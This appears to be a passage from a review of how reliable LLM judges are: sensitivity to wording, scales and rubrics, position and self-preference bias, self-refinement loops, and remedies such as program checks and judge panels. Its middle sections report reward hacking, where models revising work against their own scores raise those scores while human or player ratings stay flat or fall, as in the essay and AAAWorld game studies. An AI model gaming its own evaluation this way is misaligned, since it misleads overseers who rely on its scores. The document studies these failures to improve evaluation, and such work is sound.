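Symbols: X = wall, . = floor, P = player, K = key, D = door.
```

A judge should give the dungeon the same score under both. Other changes affect more than the words, and some of them should change the score:

| Change | Example | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| None (repeat run) | Send wording 1 again | No |
| Paraphrase | Replace wording 1 with wording 2 | No |
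| Scale | Ask for 1 to 5 instead of 0 to 100 | Only through rounding |
| Rubric | Ask how well the level fits its story | Yes, if the level does better or worse on that criterion |
| Order | Show two levels in the opposite order | No |
| Length | Pad one of two stories | Only if the padding affects quality |

### Running the same prompt again

Models usually pick each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely token. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare two answers to each of 29 questions, repeating each comparison 50 times. At the default temperature of 1, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that question. Each judge gave the same verdict every time on about a third of the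 questions, but on eight of the 29, more than 20% of its verdicts differed from the most common one. At temperature zero, the average fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

The order of the two answers varied at random between the repeated runs, so some of the 13.6% may come from position bias.

The judges also scored each answer separately on a ten-point scale. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, so a single score had a margin of error of about 1.2 points. The average gap between the two answers was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

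Temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical verdicts with newer models either. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested 25 judges, nearly all at temperature zero, on four tasks. When they sent exactly the same prompt twice, the share of matching verdicts ranged from 63% to 100% across combinations of judge and task, and was at least 99% in about a third of them.

In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), the average alignment score of the judge Qwen3-32B varied by at most 0.6 points across three temperatures. The paper treats this as an upper limit on variation between runs, but it applies only to the average, where changes to individual verdicts can cancel out.

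### The same request in different words

Yagubyan also wrote a second prompt meant to ask for the same judgment, and ran each prompt 20 times on each of ten questions. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases (each case is one judge on one question). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. The second prompt also told the judge to work step by step, so it wasn't a pure paraphrase. Chance may explain some of the reversals too, because a judge that is almost evenly split on a question can produce different majorities in two sets of 20 runs with the same prompt.

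Bellibatlu and colleagues handled this problem better. Each judge saw every item four times, twice under one wording and twice under another. One pair of instructions, for example, asked whether a statement was "factually correct" or "accurate". The researchers then calculated:

effect of rewording = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical prompts

If a judge gives the same verdict 95% of the time when the prompt is identical and 89% of the time when the wording changes, the effect is −6 points. These are the average effects:

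| Task | Possible verdicts | Effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | Yes or no | −5.7 points |
| Pick the better answer | A or B | −4.5 points |
| Pick the more relevant passage | A or B | −3.4 points |

The averages exclude any combination of judge and task with less than 90% agreement on identical prompts. This is sensible because the subtraction makes a very noisy judge look stable. A judge that flipped a coin would agree with itself half the time whether or not the wording changed, so the measured effect of wording would be zero.

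Much of the large effect on coherence comes from the five-point scale. When the researchers counted ratings of 4 and 5 as high and the rest as low, the effect shrank from −18.1 to −7.4 points. The two-option tasks may also understate instability, because a judge's confidence in a "yes" can fall without the answer changing to "no".

On coherence, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2 points, while Llama 3 8B lost 33.2. Within the Qwen3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model wasn't consistently more stable than the smaller ones. The 25 judges included Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K3, but most were small or medium-sized, and none came from OpenAI. The researchers didn't have people check whether the paired instructions called for the same judgment.

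*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, with five wordings of each prompt. It measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Five identical runs at a temperature near zero had a kappa of 0.89. The paper gives two different averages for the five wordings, 0.40 and 0.24. People who rated the same material under the different wordings had a kappa of 0.80, so the rewording seems to have affected them much less than the models.

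Even the higher figure of 0.40 may understate the judges' consistency. Fleiss's kappa counts a change from 7 to 8 as heavily as a change from 1 to 10, which penalizes long scales. Identical prompts at a temperature of 0.7 had a kappa of only 0.39, so ordinary randomness can apparently change a judge's scores about as much as rewording does.

Smaller edits can matter too. Choi and colleagues added typos, line breaks or synonyms to the prompts of seven judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used a statistical model from educational testing that treats each version of the prompt as an exam question and estimates each artefact's quality from its scores. A judge counted as consistent on a criterion only if the spread in estimated quality among artefacts with the same score varied by no more than 10% between versions of the prompt, and at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality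 reflected real differences rather than uncertainty.

No judge was consistent on every criterion. GPT-4o met both conditions for the relevance, consistency and fluency of summaries but not for their coherence. When the judges scored images, none was consistent on any criterion, so scores given to games from screenshots may also be inconsistent. The 10% limit is strict, though, and a judge can exceed it without changing many of its scores.

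### A different rating scale

To compare scores from different scales, researchers usually convert them to a range from 0 to 1:

converted score = (score − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) compared 16 rating scales by converting all scores to a range from 0 to 1. An 85 on a 0–100 scale becomes 0.85, and a 4 on a 1–5 scale becomes 0.75. Five models rated 11,700 texts for political leaning, sentiment or toxicity. The models were recent but cheaper ones, such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and ran at their lowest reasoning settings.

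Changing one feature of the scale moved the converted scores by about 0.10 on average. It also moved about 20% of the texts into a different third of the score range (low, middle or high). More reasoning reduced these changes only slightly in the three open models.

Rounding explains some of the movement. On a three-point scale, the only converted scores are 0, 0.5 and 1. If the true scores were spread evenly, rounding alone would move them by an average of 0.125. The difference between the whole-number and decimal versions of the three-point scales was 0.146, so rounding could explain most of it. For the 21-point scales, rounding would account for only about 0.013 of the 0.078 difference. Some of the rest may be variation between runs, because the researchers didn't run the models at temperature zero or subtract the variation from repeating the same prompt.

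Toxicity scores shifted in one direction, which variation between runs can't explain. The models put 47% to 52% of the comments in the top third of decimal scales centered on zero, such as −5 to 5, but only 12% to 22% in the top third of scales without negative numbers. Jo and colleagues suggest that the models treated zero as "not toxic", although the instructions gave that meaning to the lowest number. Similarly, a rating of how well a dungeon fits its story runs from no fit to a close fit, so a scale centered on zero could cause the same confusion.

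Stronger models made a similar mistake. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on about 500 sentences each for sentiment and toxicity. When the judges used a scale from −3 to 3, they rated toxicity an average of 0.31 points higher than people did, after conversion to a 1–7 scale. Longer prompts that explained the numbers reduced the problem. Changing only the scale shifted a judge's average error by as much as 0.93 points.

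The judges also came closer to the average human rating on finer scales, missing it by 0.44 points on scales from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 100, compared with 0.55 on the two seven-point scales. The finer scales had a built-in advantage, because the averages of 10 or 15 people's ratings usually include decimals, and even a perfect judge limited to whole numbers from 1 to 7 would miss them by about 0.25 points. In Choi and colleagues' test on dialogues, moving from three points to five made the estimates of quality more reliable, but moving to seven brought no consistent further gain.

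### A different rubric

A judge may not be sensitive enough to changes in the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 health conversations with answers by two small models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each answer, another model rewrote one criterion to mean the opposite, so the judge should have reversed its verdict. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, did so for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's.

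In most of the other cases, the judge marked both the original criterion and its opposite as violated. This isn't always a contradiction. For example, an answer that doesn't mention a dose would fail both "gives the right dose" and its supposed opposite, "gives a wrong dose." The researchers checked the pairs by hand but may have missed some like this.

The counts still suggest poor judging, because two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same overall pass rates would differ in 17.0% of cases for Gemma and 32.7% for Llama, almost exactly the observed figures. So there is no sign that reversing the criterion made the judge more likely to reverse its verdict. But this result comes from one seven-billion-parameter model from 2024, and the researchers didn't test any frontier models.

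More realistic edits to a rubric can raise one judge's agreement with human raters and lower another's. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges of school essays and of how well chatbot answers followed instructions. Adding context and three scored examples to the rubric for one set of essays raised GPT-4o's Kendall correlation with human ratings of word choice from 0.45 to 0.55, but lowered Llama's from 0.55 to 0.51.

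For the chatbot answers, they compared one overall score with a checklist of yes-or-no questions. These are the Kendall correlations with people's ratings in the same format:

| Format | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Checklist, all questions in one request | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Checklist, one question per request | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The judges leaned heavily toward "yes" when all the questions were in one request. On the essays, asking about each criterion separately made less difference and sometimes lowered agreement. The same dungeon checklist could therefore give different results depending on whether the questions are asked together or separately.

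Adding detail to the prompt can also change the kind of mistake a judge makes. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had their ten models check answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers. With detailed instructions and examples, the share of errors that were false passes fell by 28.9 percentage points, while overall accuracy hardly changed. The judges erred in about 3.5% of cases, so this shift affected roughly one verdict in a hundred.

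In the study by Jo and colleagues, changing the scale moved scores by almost the same amount with a detailed rubric as without one. More detail can also reduce agreement with people, as it did in Chhun and colleagues' study of stories when the human raters' guidelines were added to the prompt.

### The order and length of the candidates

The judges in Gondara and colleagues' study favored answers because of their position, but not all judges do. Bellibatlu and colleagues showed judges every pair in both orders. The median judge picked the first passage 51.8% of the time and the first chatbot answer 50.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no bias. But people clearly preferred one option in most of these pairs, and position matters more when the two options are close in quality.

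Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini preferred answer A on 21 of 29 questions and interprets this as a preference for whichever answer comes first. But elsewhere in the paper, A is the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote and B is the one GPT-4o wrote. If the count uses the same labels, it could show self-preference instead. A study can avoid this confusion by recording each answer's author and position separately.

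Length is harder to test than order, because a longer text usually has different content and people often prefer longer answers. In the chatbot comparisons that Bellibatlu and colleagues drew on, people chose the longer answer about 70% of the time, so a judge could often agree with them just by comparing lengths. To prevent this, the researchers selected pairs so that the longer answer won exactly half the time. Of the 25 judges, 24 still picked the human favorite at least 65% of the time, so they must have used more than length. But this doesn't measure how much length influenced them. A direct test would be to pad a story without adding content and check whether its score rises.

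### Evidence that judges are fairly stable

Some studies found that prompt design makes little practical difference. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that, across 240 combinations of model, scale and prompt, the judges' average ratings differed from people's by only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. For sentiment, the level of detail in the prompt hardly mattered.

Their judges also assessed 96.5% of the exam answers correctly, but this figure is less impressive. For most questions, the researchers treated the verdict shared by at least 90% of the 60 judge designs as correct. This rule would have guaranteed an average accuracy of about 90% even if the judges had got every remaining question wrong.

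Agreement with people can stay similar even when individual scores change. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), removing the list of valid scores from the prompt changed about 30% of scores by one point. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human score under both prompts or neither for 439 of 495 items. Subasic and colleagues compared their original wording with the best of the five on three datasets. The correlations with human ratings were 0.42 and 0.44 on the first dataset, 0.47 and 0.49 on the second, and 0.49 for both wordings on the third.

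These results fit the evidence of instability if rewording mostly moves scores up and down at random. But the effect isn't always small or random. In *AgentJudgeBench*, changing the prompt's format moved the judge's alignment score by more than five points for one combination of judge and generator, and had a different effect for another.

Another objection is that much of the apparent sensitivity comes from how researchers process the replies. Hua and colleagues, cited by Bellibatlu and colleagues, argue that rigid answer matching makes models look more sensitive to prompts than they are. If a program accepts only "YES" and the model replies "Yes, it is accurate", the program may record a change that never happened. Hua and colleagues were discussing models that take tests, but the same problem can affect judges. The program couldn't read 22% of one Claude Sonnet model's relevance judgments,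 and these counted as disagreements.

However, answer matching can't explain the largest effect of rewording, which was on the coherence task, because the program could read at least 99% of each judge's replies on that task.

### What to disclose

To make its scores repeatable, a report should include:

- the exact version of the judge, the date of the runs, and the software used to reach it;
- the full prompt, including the rubric, any examples and the explanation of the symbols;
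- the scale, the meaning of its lowest, middle and highest values, and any conversion or pass mark;
- the temperature, reasoning setting and limit on the length of replies;
- whether the judge saw the criteria together or separately;
- the order of the candidates, and how the study handled ties and verdicts that changed with the order;
- the number of runs, how the study combined them, and how often identical runs agreed;
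- how a program read the replies, and how many were refusals or unreadable;
- the results with at least one paraphrase and one other scale.

The software used to access a judge may change how the judge runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 through a direct connection and through an agent program that sent items in batches of 50 and offered no control over temperature. When judging coherence, the model gave the same verdict twice on 99.8% of identical prompts with the direct connection, but on only 68.4% with the agent program.

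Even with all these details, someone who repeats the study later may get different scores, because a provider can update a model without changing its public name. Saving the model identifier that the provider returns with each reply would reveal some of these updates.

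## What happens when a model revises its work using its own scores?

When a model revises its work to improve the score it gives itself, that score usually rises. Quality measured another way may rise too, but it often stays flat and sometimes falls. Part of this gap appears even with an unbiased judge, because the draft with the highest score tends to be one that the judge has overrated.

### Choosing the best of eight drafts

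Suppose a model writes eight drafts of a story and a judge scores each one. Suppose also that the drafts' true quality and the judge's error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the error averages zero and is independent of quality, the scores have a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1 points. The highest of eight random values from a bell curve is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning draft's score is on average about 14.1 × 1.42 ≈ 20 points above the mean.

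On average, about 10 points of that gain come from the chosen draft being better and about 10 from the judge overrating it, so only half of the gain is real. The choice was still worth making, since knowing the true quality of every draft would have raised the gain to only 14 points.

Scoring the winning draft again reveals the inflation only if the judge's error changes between runs. If the judge makes the same error every time, the second score will be just as inflated.

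A constant error doesn't affect the choice, but a taste that the writer and the judge share can, because some drafts satisfy it more than others. Suppose both like ornate prose, and this taste moves the scores with a standard deviation of another 10 points:

| What affects the scores besides quality | Score gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | 20 | 10 |
| Random error and a taste unrelated to quality | 25 | 8 |
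| Random error and a taste for something that tends to make drafts worse (correlation −0.5) | 20 | 5 |

The first and last rows have the same score gain, so the gain alone doesn't show how much the drafts improved. Revision can make things worse than choosing among eight independent drafts, because a writer that reads the judge's comments can add more ornament in every round, while a judge that only chooses is limited to the ornament already in the drafts.

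Real judges often do worse than the one in the example. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings. But choosing the answer it scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved. Much of the overall correlation came from differences between prompts. The correlation among answers to the same prompt was only 0.27, compared with 0.71 in the eight-draft example, where the judge achieves 71% of the possible gain. Other models wrote the answers, so self-preference doesn't explain the result.

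*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested what happens when a model chooses among its own answers. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and judged them without running them. With one program per problem, the judge accepted about 47% of the programs, and 27% passed hidden tests. When the judge could choose from all 16, it accepted about 88% of its choices but only 29% passed, so almost all of the rise in its scores was error.

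### Revising games with four kinds of feedback

*AAAWorld* includes a direct test of revision in games. GPT-6 Astra built 15 games in each of two agent programs, Codex and OpenCode, which let a model edit files and run code. It then revised each of these 30 games three times, separately for each of four kinds of feedback, producing 360 revised versions:

- **Fixed instructions** told it to extend the game and replace placeholder art, then to test and repair the game, and finally to polish it.
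- **Auto reports** gave it the game's latest Auto score and listed the checklist items that had lost points or remained unverified, with the expected and observed behavior.
- **Developer notes** were short critiques from experienced game developers.
- **Player feedback** consisted of average ratings and a summary of players' comments.

Astra also produced the Auto reports, so the same model wrote the games and judged them. Players rated every version without knowing which kind of feedback had guided it. The table shows the change from the first version to the fourth, on 100-point scales:

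| Feedback | Auto, Codex | Players, Codex | Auto, OpenCode | Players, OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | +1.79 | +0.13 | +2.81 | −0.62 |
| Auto reports | +3.49 | −3.72 | +4.45 | −2.97 |
| Developer notes | +1.51 | +3.88 | +3.51 | +2.55 |
| Player feedback | +3.55 | +5.19 | +2.30 | +4.93 |

With Auto reports, Auto scores rose and players' ratings fell in both Codex and OpenCode. The ratings fell by about a third of the standard deviation between games, and the researchers report no significance test for this drop. They did find a significant final difference between player feedback and Auto reports, of 8.92 points in Codex and 7.89 in OpenCode.

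Auto checklist scores rose with every kind of feedback, so the reports explain only part of the increase. The reports raised scores by about 1.7 points more than the fixed instructions did in Codex, and by about 1.6 points more in OpenCode. In Codex, player feedback raised Auto scores slightly more than the reports did, so improving the checklist score doesn't have to make the result worse for players.

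Revisions based on Auto reports also fixed little of what players disliked. Players graded each of the 30 original games on four qualities, and 32 of the 120 typical grades were below B. After three revisions, 7 of those 32 had reached B with Auto reports, compared with 24 with the fixed instructions and 29 with player feedback. Of the 88 grades that started at B or better, 60 were still B or better with Auto reports, 68 with the fixed instructions and 80 with player feedback.

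The lead of player feedback over Auto reports is probably exaggerated. Players who had earlier given feedback on the same game supplied 159 of the 420 ratings of the final versions made with player feedback, and people may like seeing their own suggestions carried out. Without these players, the lead shrinks to 3.67 points in Codex and 5.01 in OpenCode. In a separate analysis that used median ratings and corrected for each player's leniency, the lead was still significant in Codex but not in OpenCode.

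### Was the judge or the checklist to blame?

The design can't separate the effect of Astra judging its own work from the effect of the checklist being narrow, because Astra never received checklist reports from a different model or its own free-form criticism.

The checklist seems the more likely cause. The original games already averaged 88 on Auto, so the reports could address only the remaining 12 points. At that level, as described earlier, Auto scores are almost unrelated to players' opinions. One racing game had reversed steering until player feedback led to a fix. A car that turns the wrong way still responds to every key, so it could pass the checklist's keyboard items. Astra also showed no sign of favoring its own games on this checklist.

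A study could separate the two causes by having Opus 5.5 fill in the same checklist for Astra's games. If players' ratings fell just as much, self-judging would be an unlikely explanation. Astra could also write free-form criticism of another group of its games, to test self-judging without the checklist.

Player feedback also showed the agent how the game was doing on the measure that would decide the final result, which may partly explain why the feedback worked.

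*Fabula* (Mirowski, Wedin and colleagues, 2026) describes a writing tool from Google DeepMind whose developers used an automatic judge to guide their changes to the story generator. The judge scored stories on 63 guidelines, mostly from books on storytelling, such as whether there is a clear climax. Its preferences correlated with people's at 0.83. Expert writers who tried the tool praised its scene structure, but some called its output "generic" or "corny". The researchers suspect that penalizing inconsistencies may also remove the oddities that experienced writers value. But they didn't compare writers' opinions with and without the judge's influence, so the writing might have been just as generic without it.

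### Essays and translations in 2024

The first experiments of this kind used self-refinement, in which a model writes, criticizes and rewrites a text without further training. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 human-written college application essays. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 scored each essay from 1 to 10, gave advice and rewrote the essay, five times in all. Three people rated each version, and no rater saw two versions from the same series of revisions.

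GPT-3.5's scores for the rewritten essays rose well above the human ratings, which fell toward the end. This is reward hacking, in which a score rises without improvement in what it is supposed to measure. The human ratings kept rising along with the model's only for grammar and punctuation. The gap was smaller for GPT-4, and human ratings of its later rewrites were rising.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the writer and judge are vulnerable to the same shortcuts because they are the same model. This is doubtful as a full explanation, because GPT-3.5's scores stayed close to the human ratings when it scored the same essays in a fresh conversation, where it should have had the same vulnerabilities. The inflation seems to depend on the shared conversation, perhaps because the judge could see that the writer had followed its advice. The gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings was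 also no longer statistically significant when the writer and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, but with only 23 essays per condition, the study could have missed a moderate gap.

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran up to ten rounds of self-refinement with six models on translation, mathematics and a writing task with required words. They defined self-bias as the model's score for its own output minus the true score. In one example, GPT-4 translated a Yoruba sentence about four-month-old mice as one about four rats. Its revisions changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", but didn't correct the mistranslation. GPT-4's score for the translation rose from −11 to 0, which means no errors, while the human score stayed at −11.

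A human rater checked 50 translations from before and after ten rounds of self-revision. On a 25-point scale, GPT-4 overrated its own translations by 8.1 points before the revisions and 14.6 after, and Gemini by 9.6 before and 17.6 after. The rater checked translations from three models, and none had measurably improved.

The procedure produces some of this growth. A model kept a revision only if it scored higher than the previous version, so the current version's score could only go up. Random scoring errors alone would have been enough to raise it, as with the eight drafts. In a separate test, LLaMA2-7B overrated single translations by 8.8 points and the best-scored of 32 by 20.9. Xu and colleagues call this increase an amplification of self-bias, but random errors would also make the overrating grow with the number of candidates. Random errors can't, however, explain the 8.8 points for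 a single translation.

### Harm from the rewriting itself

Sometimes rewriting itself makes the work worse, whatever the judge advises. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite turn pictures of tables into web code, score the result and revise it seven times. A program then scored every version against reference code on a scale from 0 to 1.

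For 476 tables from company reports, the average fell from 0.792 to 0.772, with 42% of tables getting worse and 24% getting better. For 272 tables from more varied documents, the average hardly changed, although many individual tables got better or worse. On the company tables, keeping the version that the model scored highest gave worse results on average than always keeping the first. Always choosing the version that was actually best would have gained 0.019.

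Kim then removed the judge's comments and told the model only to improve its previous version. For the 99 tables completed in both runs, the average loss was the same with and without comments. Later runs without comments showed little or no average loss, though a few tables still got much worse. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain.

Some of these losses may not matter to readers. The model often turned section labels into full-width headings. The reference code doesn't do this, but some people might prefer it. In AAAWorld, players' ratings barely changed with the fixed instructions, so rewriting alone probably doesn't explain why ratings fell with Auto reports.

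### Training on its own verdicts

A model can also judge its own answers during training. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems with its reasoning suppressed, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. On 1,319 test problems, the share of its own answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

After the training, other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers. A Llama model's acceptance rate for them rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma model's rose from 76% to 92%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the judge's acceptance rate stayed in line with accuracy, which rose by three percentage points.

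Suppressing the reasoning made this problem much worse. A judge's acceptance rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, because only wrong answers can be wrongly accepted. With reasoning suppressed, that share was about 80%. When the models could reason normally, they got 76% to 88% of the answers right, and the acceptance rate exceeded the true accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. Two of five training runs with a Gemma model showed no inflation.

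### When self-feedback helps

Weak first drafts contain more errors for a judge to miss, but they also leave more room for improvement. Kim tested six generators and found that revision tended to help those with the most room to improve. One weak generator gained about 0.09, while a strong one lost about 0.06. Six generators are too few to confirm this pattern, and measuring the room for improvement requires the correct answers.

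Self-feedback also works better when faults are easy to spot. In Xu and colleagues' writing task, GPT-3.5 had to include about 30 given concepts in a short text. According to a program that checked for the words, about 2% of its texts included them all at first, and about 20% did by the fifth round. The texts did improve, though the model's own scores rose faster.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted a fault, such as a reversed condition in code, in each of a set of good answers. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the faults when told only to improve the answer and 96% when given a comment from a simulated user. The smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 43% without the comment and 78% with it.

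Judges often failed to notice when feedback had improved a revision. When Gemini 3 Flash had fixed a fault only in the version it revised with feedback, a stronger judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred that version just 55% of the time. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Flash judge pairs of Qwen's revisions in which only one had fixed the fault. It chose correctly 88% of the time for faults it had itself fixed without feedback, but 72% of the time for those it had fixed only with feedback. This suggests that models have trouble judging the same faults they have trouble fixing, although some faults may simply be harder for any model.

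Feedback helps more when it gives the model new information. *RefineBench* (2025) tested models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields. Most models gained little from five rounds of revising on their own but improved a lot with guidance. Xu and colleagues found that translations improved steadily when the error reports came from a program with access to a correct translation. The reports gave the place, type and severity of each error but not the correction. In one translation, GPT-4 used them to change "rats" to "mice".

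Training can also make a model a better critic of its own work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) trained a model to find errors in mathematical proofs and added a check on whether the errors it reported were real. It then rewarded the proof writer for finding and fixing problems before it finished, and the resulting system did well on competition mathematics. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes a related procedure in which a model scores each of its solutions several times, averages the scores, and revises the best solutions using the harshest reviews. Averaging reduces random errors but can't correct for a problem that every review misses.

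The evidence for stories is much thinner. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), one model wrote stories for young children and revised them in response to a model acting as editor. Two professional writers and a designer found the revised stories more coherent and closer to the elements the players had chosen. The researchers call this review preliminary and plan to compare the scores with the opinions of teachers and children.

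## Which changes make the scores more dependable?

The two best-supported remedies are to let a program check everything it can and to have people check a random sample of the rest. Other changes help less. A panel of judges evens out individual quirks but not shared mistakes. Hiding the author's name is easy, but a judge may still give higher scores to its own style.

### Checks by a program

A search program would reject the example dungeon every time with almost no computation, while GPT-5.4 with reasoning off accepted nearly all the unsolvable mazes it was given. Questions such as whether the player can reach the key therefore don't belong in a judging prompt. Someone still has to write and test the program, and it can't check whether a level suits its story.

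*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that self-improving systems should use fixed checks alongside the judge. Its evidence is weak, because a model labeled 39 of the 54 code samples, all the judges and agents came from one model family, and the proposed judge is untested. The maze results are stronger evidence for using fixed checks on game levels.

The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers some newer judges that run checks themselves before giving a verdict. A level judge could call a path-finding program, for example. Recording the program's result directly would be safer than letting the judge reinterpret it.

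### Reference answers

A reference answer helps a lot when a question has one right answer, but a wrong reference misleads the judge. In Puzzling-Bench, incomplete references may have let one judge favor models related to it. Someone therefore has to write each reference and make sure it is correct.

A level has no single right answer, but parts of the task may have one. If the story calls for a bridge and two guards, a person can list them in advance. A program could then count the guards, and the judge would assess whether the bridge's location makes sense.

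### A different judge, or several

Using a different model as the judge prevents the generator from favoring its own work, but the new judge has biases too. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human votes on 23 pairs of AI systems for which people had a clear preference. With only 25 verdicts per pair, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reliably picked the system people preferred in 22 pairs. At every sample size tested, Sonnet failed to do so on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16.

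If a judge prefers the wrong system, collecting more verdicts only makes the wrong result look more certain. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows mathematically that collecting more items reduces the error from the choice of items, but not the error from disagreement between judges. Changing judges partway through a study is also risky. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) warns that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes.

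A panel makes the result less dependent on any one judge, but only if its members make different mistakes. If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ, then k judges are worth this many independent ones:

effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation among nine judges was 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with this correlation would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, so no voting rule could have found the right answers to those items. If the judges' errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

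*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. The models made some of the same errors, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate this overlap. According to the paper, counting ten judges' votes on 100 pairs as 1,000 separate observations makes the result look more certain than it is.

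Choosing a panel's judges carefully makes them more independent but improves accuracy very little. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), replacing one or two members of a five-judge panel raised its effective size by 24% to 48% but its accuracy by at most 0.26 percentage points.

### Learning how to combine judges

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, trained small models to combine the scores of ten judges, each of which rated one quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. They measured how much of the variation in the target ratings each method could predict:

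| Method | Variation predicted |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 35% |
| Average of ten judges | 50% |
| Simple linear rescaling | 54% |
| Best learned combination | 58% |

More than half of the gain over plain averaging therefore comes from adjusting the scale, which is much simpler than learning how to combine ten scores. The single judge was also at a disadvantage because it rated only one quality.

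The learned combinations held up better when the researchers distorted the judges' scales. The main problem is that no people rated the answers. A language model supplied the target ratings while playing 14 characters, including a child and a professor. The study therefore shows that judges can predict a model's imitation of human taste, which may differ from people's actual taste.

UDA, the method Zhang and colleagues developed, needs no human ratings for training. A small network moves each judge's ratings toward the average of all the judges' ratings, using information such as how closely an answer resembles the judge's own. On one set of questions, the judges' ratings of their own answers ranged from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' ratings. UDA narrowed that range to between 15% below and 4% above.

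UDA pulls judges toward the same consensus they are measured against, so some narrowing of the gaps between their scores is almost guaranteed. The rise in average correlation with human rankings, from 0.65 to 0.81, is better evidence that the method helps, but a plain average of the judges' scores might do about as well without any training. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that UDA can reinforce a bias that most of the judges share.

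### Hiding the author

Removing author names from the prompt is easy and clearly worthwhile, since Chae and colleagues found that labels alone could shift scores. Disguising the text itself has a smaller effect. Mahbub and Feng tested two-word edits, and most of the votes for wrong answers remained.

Heavier paraphrasing backfired in the same study, and it can also spoil the prose of a story the judge is supposed to assess. Swapping a level's symbols avoids that problem, but there seems to be no evidence yet that it makes judges fairer.

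### Fixed rubrics and adjusted scores

A judge may interpret a rubric differently each time it reads it. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RULERS, a three-stage system meant to prevent this. First, a model turns the human rubric into a checklist with scoring rules, and the system reuses that checklist for every text. Next, the judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and cites evidence from the text. A program checks whether the evidence meets the rules for that kind of item.

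The last stage uses 200 texts that people have already scored. A regression fitted to these texts combines the checklist results into one number. The system then converts this number to the human scale by matching percentiles, so a text at the 80th percentile on the judge's scale gets the human score at the 80th percentile.

Hong and colleagues used a weighted kappa to measure agreement between the judges and people, with an error of two points counting four times as much as an error of one. On student essays, agreement for the four judges ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 when they gave a single overall score, and from 0.68 to 0.72 with RULERS. On summaries, RULERS raised GPT-4o's agreement from 0.17 to 0.42, but the Llama judges did better with another method.

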